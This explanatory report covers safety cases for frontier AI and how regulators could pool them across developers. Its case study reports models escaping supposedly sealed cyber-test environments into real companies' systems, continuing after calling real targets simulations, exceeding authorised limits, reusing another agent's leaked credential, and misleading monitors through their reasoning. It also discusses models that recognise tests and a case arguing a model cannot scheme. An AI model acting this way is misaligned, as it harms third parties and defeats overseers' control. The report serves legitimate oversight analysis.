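# Pooling AI developers' safety cases to find industry-wide risks

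## What a safety case is and what a regulator does with it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. The company that wants to build or run the system usually writes it. A reviewer then examines it, and a decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a government regulator, decides whether the system goes ahead. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear engineers were the first to adopt the method formally, in 1965. It has since spread to offshore oil, healthcare, military aircraft and self-driving cars.

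Regulators traditionally wrote design rules and checked each product against them. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that such rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). With a safety case, the company must examine the whole system and argue that it is safe. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

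Since 2024, researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and some developers have started to write them. A regulator that receives documents from several developers could also compare them to find risks that no single document shows. This practice, called pooled review, has a history in nuclear power and other hazardous industries, but it is still largely a proposal for full AI safety cases.

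### The four parts, with an example

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Suppose a developer plans to offer a new model to anyone with a free online account, and the worry is that someone might use it to help make a biological weapon.

The objective defines "safe enough". Here it might be that the model gives such an attacker no serious help. Buhl and colleagues also sketch a numerical objective, under which the risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. They expect early AI safety cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold, which is only a proxy for the risk.

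The argument connects the objective to the evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call the kind needed here an inability argument, and its standard form has six links:

1. A red team, people whose job is to think like attackers, has worked out how someone might use the model to cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model which fails them could not help with the real thing.
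3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has trained it specifically to pass them.
4. That extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will stay this weak for as long as it is on offer.
6. The red team is roughly as good as real attackers at finding routes to harm.

The evidence includes capability test results, a description of how the testers ran the tests, the expert opinion behind the choice of threshold, and forecasts of how far later tools might improve the model. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and better surrounding software, and must write a new case once the model's gains exceed that allowance. A case written for access through an account would also no longer apply if the model's weights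 were put online for anyone to download.

The test results are direct evidence for the third link only. If the testers did poorly at elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can), the model may fail a task that a patient attacker could get it to complete. Clymer and colleagues single out the sixth link as hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find the best way to combine a model with other software.

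If a model succeeds at dangerous tasks in testing, its developer needs an argument other than inability. The developer may claim that safeguards would stop the harm (control), that the model reliably behaves as intended (trustworthiness), or, for much more powerful systems, that trustworthy AI advisers have vouched for the model (deference). In 2024, Buhl and colleagues thought inability arguments would be enough for early safety cases but would be replaced by these others as capabilities grew. They warned that there were no well-established methods for supporting the other arguments. Two developers can therefore argue that they meet the same objective in ways that have very little in common.

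### Safety frameworks and system cards

AI developers publish two other kinds of document that readers easily confuse with safety cases. One is the safety framework, a company-wide policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards each one triggers. The research organisation METR compared three developers' frameworks in an early edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they included conditions for halting development and rules on when to test. OpenAI's safety framework is the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

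A system card is published with a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues remark that system cards arguably already make inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, but only implicitly. The reader sees that the model scored poorly on a set of dangerous tasks and has to work out why that makes it safe enough.

Like a system card, a safety case concerns one system, but it must also spell out its reasoning and defend the company's framework. According to Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the model sits below the company's threshold and explain why a model below that threshold poses no unacceptable risk.

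Full safety cases are still scarce in AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) described them as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines covered reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, but not deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026). By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) included safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced. Using safety cases internally does not mean giving them to a regulator, though, and the law mostly requires developers to hand over less than a full safety case. California, for instance, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam notes in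 *United States* (2026). Here, "submission" means any of these documents, from a full safety case to an incident report.

### Judging one submission, and reading all of them

In ordinary review, a regulator judges one submission against one standard and reaches a decision about one system. The reviewer checks whether the smaller claims, if true, show that the objective is met, and whether the evidence supports each claim, and may also rerun a few of the tests. Buhl and colleagues write that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, the regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate.

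In a pooled review, a regulator reads developers' submissions together to learn about the industry as a whole. Imagine that five developers each submit the inability argument above, and that each passes. A regulator comparing all five might notice that every developer took its proxy tasks from the same supplier, or that all five assumed an attacker with no laboratory training. If the tasks are too hard, or the assumption is wrong, all five cases fail together, even though each may have looked careful on its own. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Refusing permission to one developer would not fix the problem, so the regulator would more likely commission new tests or issue guidance to everyone.

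Differences between submissions are also useful. If four of five developers list a route to harm, the regulator can ask the fifth why it left that route out, and perhaps ask the other four why they included it.

Buhl and colleagues suggest something close to pooled review: regulators could collect safety cases without any power to block a release, learn current best practice from them, and use it to write rules for less advanced models. In pooled review, regulators would read the cases for weaknesses that several developers share, rather than for good practice to copy.

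A regulator can only work with what developers write down. The method that Clymer and colleagues propose includes a step in which the developer asks whether parts of its system that are harmless on their own could do damage together, but those parts are the developer's own models, software and staff. Another company's models can appear only as part of the surroundings, so five cases written this way would describe five companies separately.

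### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

"Systemic risk" would be the obvious name for what pooled review looks for, but the EU's AI Act already uses it as a legal term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, a single model can pose systemic risk. Economists and political scientists tend to use the term for a risk that lies in the connections between many actors, as when the failure of one bank causes others to fail. Buhl and colleagues lean towards this second meaning when they name "systemic risks" among the harms that depend less closely on what a particular model can do.

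Developers' own documents make the overlap worse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both the EU's category and the "catastrophic risks" of California's law. A regulator who searched submissions for the word would find many pages about individual models. From here on, "systemic risk" has only the EU meaning, and "industry-wide risk" means risk that arises from several developers together, or that a reader can see only by looking across them.

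### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Developers know which conclusion a safety case has to reach before they start writing it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worry that developers will set out to demonstrate safety rather than assess it. They draw a comparison with a courtroom, where a lawyer's one-sidedness does little harm because an opposing lawyer argues the other side, whereas a developer writing about its own model has no opponent. Safety engineers have known about this problem for years. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call confirmation bias a natural concern with the method and observe that outside reviewers are a good defence against it but mostly arrive towards the end. When the process goes badly wrong, the result is what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps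 a decision.

There is also little evidence that safety cases make anything safer. Buhl and colleagues concede this, and note that the nature of the risks makes such evidence difficult to produce. They point to surveys in which practitioners mostly consider the method effective, which is some evidence, although these practitioners have invested their careers in it. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further complaints from the literature, including that safety cases express uncertainty badly and that their value depends on the regulatory culture around them. The second complaint is directly relevant to AI, where that culture hardly exists yet.

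Several proposals would have someone argue against the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety case authors to build countercases, full arguments that the system is *not* safe, while they are still developing the main case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, so that they weigh both sides as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. OpenAI's September guidelines include a similar process, carried out entirely by its own employees. A colleague who did not help write the case looks for flaws in it and prepares a dissent report, the training team must respond, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run, as Bu Shuqing (2026) reported in Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI Issues AI Training Safety Guidelines*.

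Defenders of safety cases reply that an explicit argument, even a biased one, gives outsiders something to check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the best test of this in AI so far. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

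The reviewers challenged the premise about stealth with two examples. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad code release sent out four million orders in 45 minutes. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, and access to a sensitive system and a failure of ordinary checks were enough to cause the damage. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage exceeds it on British losses alone. The reviewers also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

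This is decent support for the reply. The reviewers could challenge the premise because DeepMind had written it down, and they praised the case as unusually explicit. But this is a single review, done with limited help from the developer and no access to the underlying engineering documents, and finding a flaw in an argument doesn't by itself make a model safer. The review also took around four person-months. Reviewing ten cases at that depth would take one person more than three years, not counting the time needed to compare them.

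### How far the comparison with reactors and aircraft holds

Some AI safety researchers think the whole comparison with safety engineering is a mistake. An aircraft has many parts that engineers understand and can test, and the hard part is managing how they fit together. An AI product may be a fairly simple arrangement around one component that nobody understands well. The danger is also adversarial, unlike metal fatigue. Users work hard at jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, and a capable model might behave differently when tested.

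Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, make the related complaint that AI safety cases rely heavily on testing the finished model and finding nothing wrong. An aircraft, by comparison, is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made over years, and a test flight without a crash is a small part of the argument for its safety. If AI researchers adopt the name without the engineering, the long record of safety cases in other industries no longer counts in their favour. But Feakins and colleagues think much of the engineering could carry over, including hazard logs and records that follow a system from design to retirement. They are more doubtful about the quantitative methods.

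Pooled review needs only part of this comparison to hold. Several organisations must file documents about broadly similar systems, with reasoning explicit enough for a reader to recognise the same premise in two of them. That reader must be allowed to see all the documents and have the expertise to follow them. These conditions concern institutions and paperwork, so they don't depend on whether a language model resembles a reactor core. Combining numbers from different developers requires considerably more, because a pooled failure rate means little unless the developers have counted the same kind of failure in systems that stay roughly the same between counts.

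The adversarial objection still matters when a regulator interprets pooled safety cases. If five operators report that the same type of valve passed inspection, each report adds some confidence in the valve. Reports from five developers that their models behaved well under test would add very little confidence if all five models had learned to recognise a test, so the regulator would have to check for this before relying on the agreement.

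## Risks that no single developer's safety case shows

A developer's own safety case cannot show that competitors' models have also learned to recognise a test. It may also miss small risks that add up across companies, events too rare for one company to observe, and harm that arises when one developer's system interacts with another's. Two developers may each excuse their own model by pointing to the other's. In the best-documented example of an industry-wide risk, from 2026, the shared cause was a company that several developers had hired to test their models.

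### A shared cause

A plant with two cooling pumps can survive the loss of one, and if the pumps fail independently, the chance of losing both is very small. But if both pumps draw power from the same cable, a single cable failure stops both. An inspector who examines each pump separately will pass them both and miss the shared cable.

AI developers might share an outside evaluator, a dataset, a set of test questions or a software component. Suppose three developers test their models with the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and records its answers. If a bug in the harness cuts long attempts short, all three models will look less capable than they are, and each developer will report in good faith that its model failed the dangerous tasks.

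A regulator with every developer's safety case could list the evaluators, test sets and software that each one relies on. The list would show how many safety cases depend on the same item, and so which items deserve an inspection, though it wouldn't show whether any of them is faulty.

### The Irregular case

Irregular is a Tel Aviv security-testing company whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to ComplexDiscovery. It builds simulated computer networks in which developers test whether unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure what the underlying model can do. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the systems of real organisations during Irregular's tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had believed that the test environments were cut off from the internet, and their models had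 been told the same.

The earliest known incident, in January, involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Other Anthropic models did the same from April onwards, and Google's Gemini did so in May. The developers noticed none of this until July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a different test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That news prompted Anthropic to search its records, as it explained in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, and by 24 July had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not detected anything.

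Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, according to OpenAI (2026), and told Google at the end of the month. The developers informed the public one at a time.

| Developer | When the tests took place | How it learned | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and from April | Its own search, 23–24 July; January incident found in August | 30 July; January incident in September |
| OpenAI | No firm date | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
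| Meta | No firm date | Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular, end of July | 18 September |

Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google had seen no need to disclose the incidents publicly because its model did no damage, though it had made sure that the three companies knew. Irregular had published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August, weeks before Google's confirmation, and said that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers".

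Anthropic most likely found the incidents and told Irregular, which then alerted the other developers within days. Anthropic gives exact dates for its search and its notice to Irregular, and Irregular says it acted after working with a customer on the issue. Two press accounts instead suggest that Irregular found the incidents. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) says Irregular told all four developers in late July, and The Irish Times says it alerted Google after learning of the Hugging Face breach. Constantin also dates all the incidents to May, which is too late for several of Anthropic's. The Irish Times links Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI describes that breach as separate.

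Irregular's claim that the breaches were all one issue is only partly convincing. When Google disclosed its incidents, Irregular confirmed that all four developers' breaches belonged to the same issue, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. In August it had traced the problem to a single test scenario, in which its engineers invented a company whose name happened to match a real web domain. This explanation fits OpenAI's incident and one of Anthropic's, but Anthropic reported that its three incidents came from three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared root cause does not make several events one incident. Anthropic's incidents shared the open internet connection as a cause, which Anthropic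 blamed on a misunderstanding with Irregular.

### Supplier error or shared behaviour

Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment is a supplier management problem, whereas four developers independently losing control of their models would be a model capability problem. Irregular also saw little to learn about any particular model, because the real site was so poorly secured that most frontier models could easily exploit it. In July, Anthropic largely agreed. It considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as their developers intend).

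By September, Anthropic had revised its July account, which had relied on the models' written reasoning. That reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Researchers had since rerun the models from partway through the original tests, changing the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when there were clearer signs that the internet was real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had stopped of its own accord in the original incident but carried on in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. It continued much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this.

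Anthropic concluded that its models had shown two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Irregular counted incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. These results are compatible because Irregular's rate covers every simulation, while Anthropic recreated the circumstances in which the behaviour had occurred. Anthropic was cautious about its own figures because a model that calls the replication a simulation is correct.

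These experiments covered only Anthropic's models. OpenAI's disclosure contains nothing comparable, and Google said that Gemini had stopped in all three of its incidents. The best evidence that the behaviour extends further comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In July, AISI ran cyber tests with internet access deliberately enabled. According to OpenAI, AISI recorded 19 events in which models went beyond what it had authorised, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. Irregular had no part in those tests. Unclear instructions may have contributed in both cases, because Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and AISI's prompt named some but did not cover how the models could use the open internet.

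There is also evidence that different developers' models make similar mistakes on tasks other than security tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had guessed among three wrong options. Models with the same architecture or provider tended to err together, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. The study measured mistakes on test questions and job applications, not safety failures, so the 60% figure can't be applied to cyber tests. But the results make it hard to assume that one developer's model offers an independent check on another's.

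When developers use one model to monitor another, both models can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitors, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

The supplier explanation is sound but incomplete. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. But the September experiments are good evidence that Anthropic's models also behaved badly, and AISI's results make it plausible that other developers' models would do the same. A regulator that accepted only the supplier explanation would have Irregular repair its network and take no further action. If the models' behaviour matters as well, every developer needs to test for it, including those that never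 hired Irregular.

### Whether pooled review would have helped

If the submissions named their vendors, a regulator reading all of them in June would have seen that four developers relied on the same tester. That might have prompted an inspection of the tester's environments, which could have found the problem months earlier. The submissions themselves would not have mentioned an open connection, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew of it.

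Pooled review would have had a clearer advantage after 27 July. Irregular took only two days to tell OpenAI, so a regulator could hardly have warned developers much faster, but outsiders had less information. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say on 7 August whether any other clients had been affected. A regulator with vendor names on file could have made its own list of developers to question. Without such a list, scrutiny tends to proceed one company at a time. For instance, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) responded to Meta's disclosure with a letter that questioned Meta's own containment and governance, although it also mentioned Irregular's misconfiguration.

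Vendor names alone may not be enough to trace a shared fault. Irregular used to be called Pattern Labs, according to ComplexDiscovery, so documents from different years could list one company under two names. A commentary in SC Media proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of each test run, including the test environment's version, its network access, its permitted targets and the safeguards in force. The evaluator could then work out which customers' tests had used a faulty configuration. The commentary is advice for companies that buy tests, but a regulator tracing a shared fault would need the same records.

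### Small risks that add up

Every model can meet its developer's standard while the industry's total risk exceeds what that standard would allow. For example, if twenty models could each cause harm independently, and each was just below the numerical limit that Buhl and colleagues sketched, their combined risk could be nearly twenty times that limit.

The total risk can also grow over time. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe companies that each accept a small increase in risk and never notice that the increases add up. They expect this to happen especially with accidents. If chatbots sometimes give dangerous health advice, more people will receive it as more companies relax their safeguards, even if no single chatbot gets worse.

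Risks from different models do not always add up. An attacker who can already get what he needs from one model gains little from another like it. A regulator would therefore need to know which routes to harm the submissions have in common, how many models are close to a threshold, and how many people use them. It could also compare successive submissions to see whether developers' limits were drifting. Any estimate of total risk would be rough where safety cases rely on capability thresholds.

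### Developers that cite each other

The marginal-risk argument is that releasing a system adds little risk if attackers can already use a comparable one. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of these frameworks explicitly or implicitly allowed for comparisons with competitors' models.

Under the clauses in force at that time, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small, and promised to press the US government for regulation. OpenAI set stricter conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the other developer's position, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, announce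 the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind could relax its security recommendations if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security. Meta counted a model as critical only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without it. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which could include competitors' models. Developers often revise this wording. For example, Google DeepMind added a line in February 2025 making its adoption of safety protocols depend on what others did, and removed it that September. A regulator would have to check each release against the text in force on the release date.

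The argument for such clauses is that expensive safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can switch to an unprotected equivalent. But Williams and colleagues point out that a company relying on such a clause must first correctly judge that the competitor's model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Companies keep many of their safeguards confidential, so a competitor can easily underestimate them. The third judgement also assumes that attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

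Two developers could each cite the other's model to justify their own releases. Suppose developer A releases a model, and developer B cites it to justify weaker safeguards on its own model. A then cites B's model to justify its next release. Meta's test is particularly vulnerable to this because a model counts as critical only if the catastrophe couldn't happen without it. Once two equivalent models are available, neither counts as critical, even if removing both would prevent the catastrophe. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor would prevent this circular justification if the companies measured each other's safeguards correctly, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other.

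Williams and colleagues compare the legal position to a case in which a worker develops a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine owner can truthfully say that its own precautions alone would not have prevented the disease. Some courts would still hold all the owners liable.

A regulator with both submissions could check each claim about a comparable model against that model's own safety case. If A's and B's cases each relied on a comparison with the other's model, the regulator would know that neither developer had shown the risk to be acceptable in itself. It could also use confidential details that the two companies would not show each other to check whether the competitor's safeguards really were weaker.

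### Events too rare for one company to see

Anthropic's first search found six test runs, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had reached a real organisation's systems. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 comparable runs would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of seeing any, and might have sincerely reported that it had found none. Large developers can miss incidents too, as Anthropic at first did with the January one. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which its software flagged 9.2 million for a second look, and found no further incidents as severe. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could carry out a search on that scale.

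A regulator might receive a report of one odd incident from each of six developers. Each developer could reasonably treat its own incident as a fluke, but all six might involve the same kind of task or mistake. To find such patterns, the regulator needs developers to report near misses too, since serious harm may be too rare to reveal a pattern even across the industry.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The three US agencies ask AI developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with two federal centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that reports nothing may have had no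 incidents or may have chosen not to report them.

Counts made from public disclosures depend heavily on definitions. An executive at the security company Mitiga wrote in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, but that his own tally was over 80. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but a regulator would face the same difficulty if each developer decided for itself what to count as an incident.

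### One developer's system meeting another's

OpenAI disclosed that during AISI's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. Neither developer could have predicted this from its own tests alone. One might have recorded that its agent carelessly exposed a credential, and the other that its model used a credential it had found. AISI was well placed to connect the two findings because it was testing models from OpenAI and another developer.

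People can also combine models deliberately. Suppose a harmful project has four steps, and one developer's model fails only at the second while another's fails only at the fourth. Both developers can truthfully argue that their model cannot complete the project, yet someone with access to both might get through all four steps. Williams and colleagues think attackers would probably gain something from such combinations. They also raise a more speculative risk, that several models might escape their developers' control and exchange code or strategies.

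A regulator could look for dangerous combinations by comparing which steps each model failed, if developers had broken the task down in the same way. Overall scores would not show whether one model could complete the steps that another failed. Interactions like the one involving the exposed credential are harder to find from submissions, because each would have to record what its model left behind and what it picked up, in enough detail to link one model's actions to another's.

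## What AI developers must submit and who may read it together

A regulator can compare only the documents it receives. As of December 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, receives the fullest set. California collects shorter summaries and incident reports. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that will take effect on 1 January 2027.

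| Submission | Who files | Deadline | Recipient | Combined report required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | Developers that signed the Code of Practice | By release; at least every six months for leading models | AI Office | Not in the Code |
| EU serious incident report | Same | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Not in the Code |
| California internal-use risk summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No |
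| California incident report | All frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Yes, yearly from 2027 |
| New York incident report | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, from 2027 | State of New York | Yearly report by a new state office |
| Illinois incident report | All frontier developers | 72 hours, from 2027 | A state agency and the Attorney General | Yes |
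| Illinois audit | Large frontier developers | Yearly, from 2028 | A state agency and the Attorney General | No |

### Model Reports in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed. The others must show in their own way that they comply, so their documents may be harder to compare.

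A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The Model Report must contain:

- the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, including its safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all test results that help to explain the risk, with details of the tasks, scoring and elicitation
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
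- any available reports from independent outside evaluators
- the safeguards in place and their limitations

This is close to a safety case, and closer than any other submission in the table. The developer's safety framework supplies an objective, and the Model Report supplies an argument, evidence and a scope. But the Code requires only a "detailed justification", which could be a few pages of prose, and a reviewer might have to work out which claim each test result supports. Unlike a nuclear regulator, which approves a safety case in advance, the AI Office doesn't approve a Model Report before the model's release. If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send the full version up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends its reasons without delay.

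The Code does not provide for pooled review, but the AI Office could use parts of it to carry it out. If the AI Office asks, a developer must supply a larger random sample from any relevant test. The AI Office could therefore request cyber test transcripts from every signatory and search them for the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in its own models. It could then tell all the signatories what it found, and they would have to take this into account when identifying their models' risks. An incident or near miss involving another company's similar model can also oblige a developer to update its Model Report.

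Signatories must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. A final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, must analyse the root cause. A regulator looking for a shared cause would learn most from this report, but it could arrive months after the incident.

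### Filings in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. The EU's Model Reports may not cover this use, because the EU requires them only for models headed for the market, and a company may use a model internally for months before release or never release it.

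The California summaries may be hard to compare. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose about how they handle catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law provides no way to verify that companies keep their commitments. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national standard, but the weakness it describes would also affect pooled review, since a regulator could be comparing claims that nobody had checked.

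According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about the critical incidents it has reviewed. This legally requires the office to combine submissions from several developers, but only those about incidents, not the internal-use summaries that contain developers' own assessments of risk. The office could meet this duty with a table of totals, without looking for causes the incidents had in common.

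Illinois will add outside audits, which no other state requires, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The auditor must be independent and have access to all necessary material. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, it will check whether the developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks. A clean audit would therefore be weak evidence that the framework itself was good enough. If two or three firms end up auditing every developer, their staff will be among the first people able to notice a weakness that several developers share. They may be unable to tell anyone, because auditors must follow each developer's confidentiality requirements. A mistake in one firm's method would also affect all of that firm's audits, much as Irregular's error affected four developers.

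New York's RAISE Act, like the Illinois law, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large developers and report every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised. This should make the reports easier to compare, but each state will collect its own.

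### The Commission's questions of August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, perhaps because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote publicly about the requests that weekend. A developer that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its global turnover.

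More than thirty companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The ten or so companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and the rest about copyright. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model.

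The AI Office put the same well-chosen questions to about ten developers at the same time, which is a sensible way to begin a pooled review. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it asked how developers had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release. Full answers to the first question should show which developers had hired Irregular. In November, the AI Office was still analysing what it had received.

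On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen told reporters that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

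The AI Office was thus receiving incident reports but still could not say how many incidents there had been. Each report covers one event, and a developer reports only what it has noticed and considers serious. The November questions may have helped the office count incidents at two companies. But Meta and Google had also disclosed incidents by then, and Virkkunen acknowledged that other companies were involved. In a pooled review, all of these companies would have received the same questions.

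Experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Code is clearer, because signatories promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including during development, but developers that never signed have made no such promise.

### Information that the forms leave out

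A regulator looking for industry-wide risk needs some facts that matter little when it judges a single model, most obviously which suppliers a developer used. Under the Code, a developer must explain its choice of independent outside evaluator, which would normally reveal the evaluator's name. But a company like Irregular may instead supply the simulated network for a test the developer considers its own. The developer must describe how it ran the test, and could do so in detail without naming the supplier.

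The same is true of shared tools. A Model Report must explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities, but the Code does not require the name and version of the harness. If a harness turned out to be faulty, the AI Office could not tell from the required information which results it had affected.

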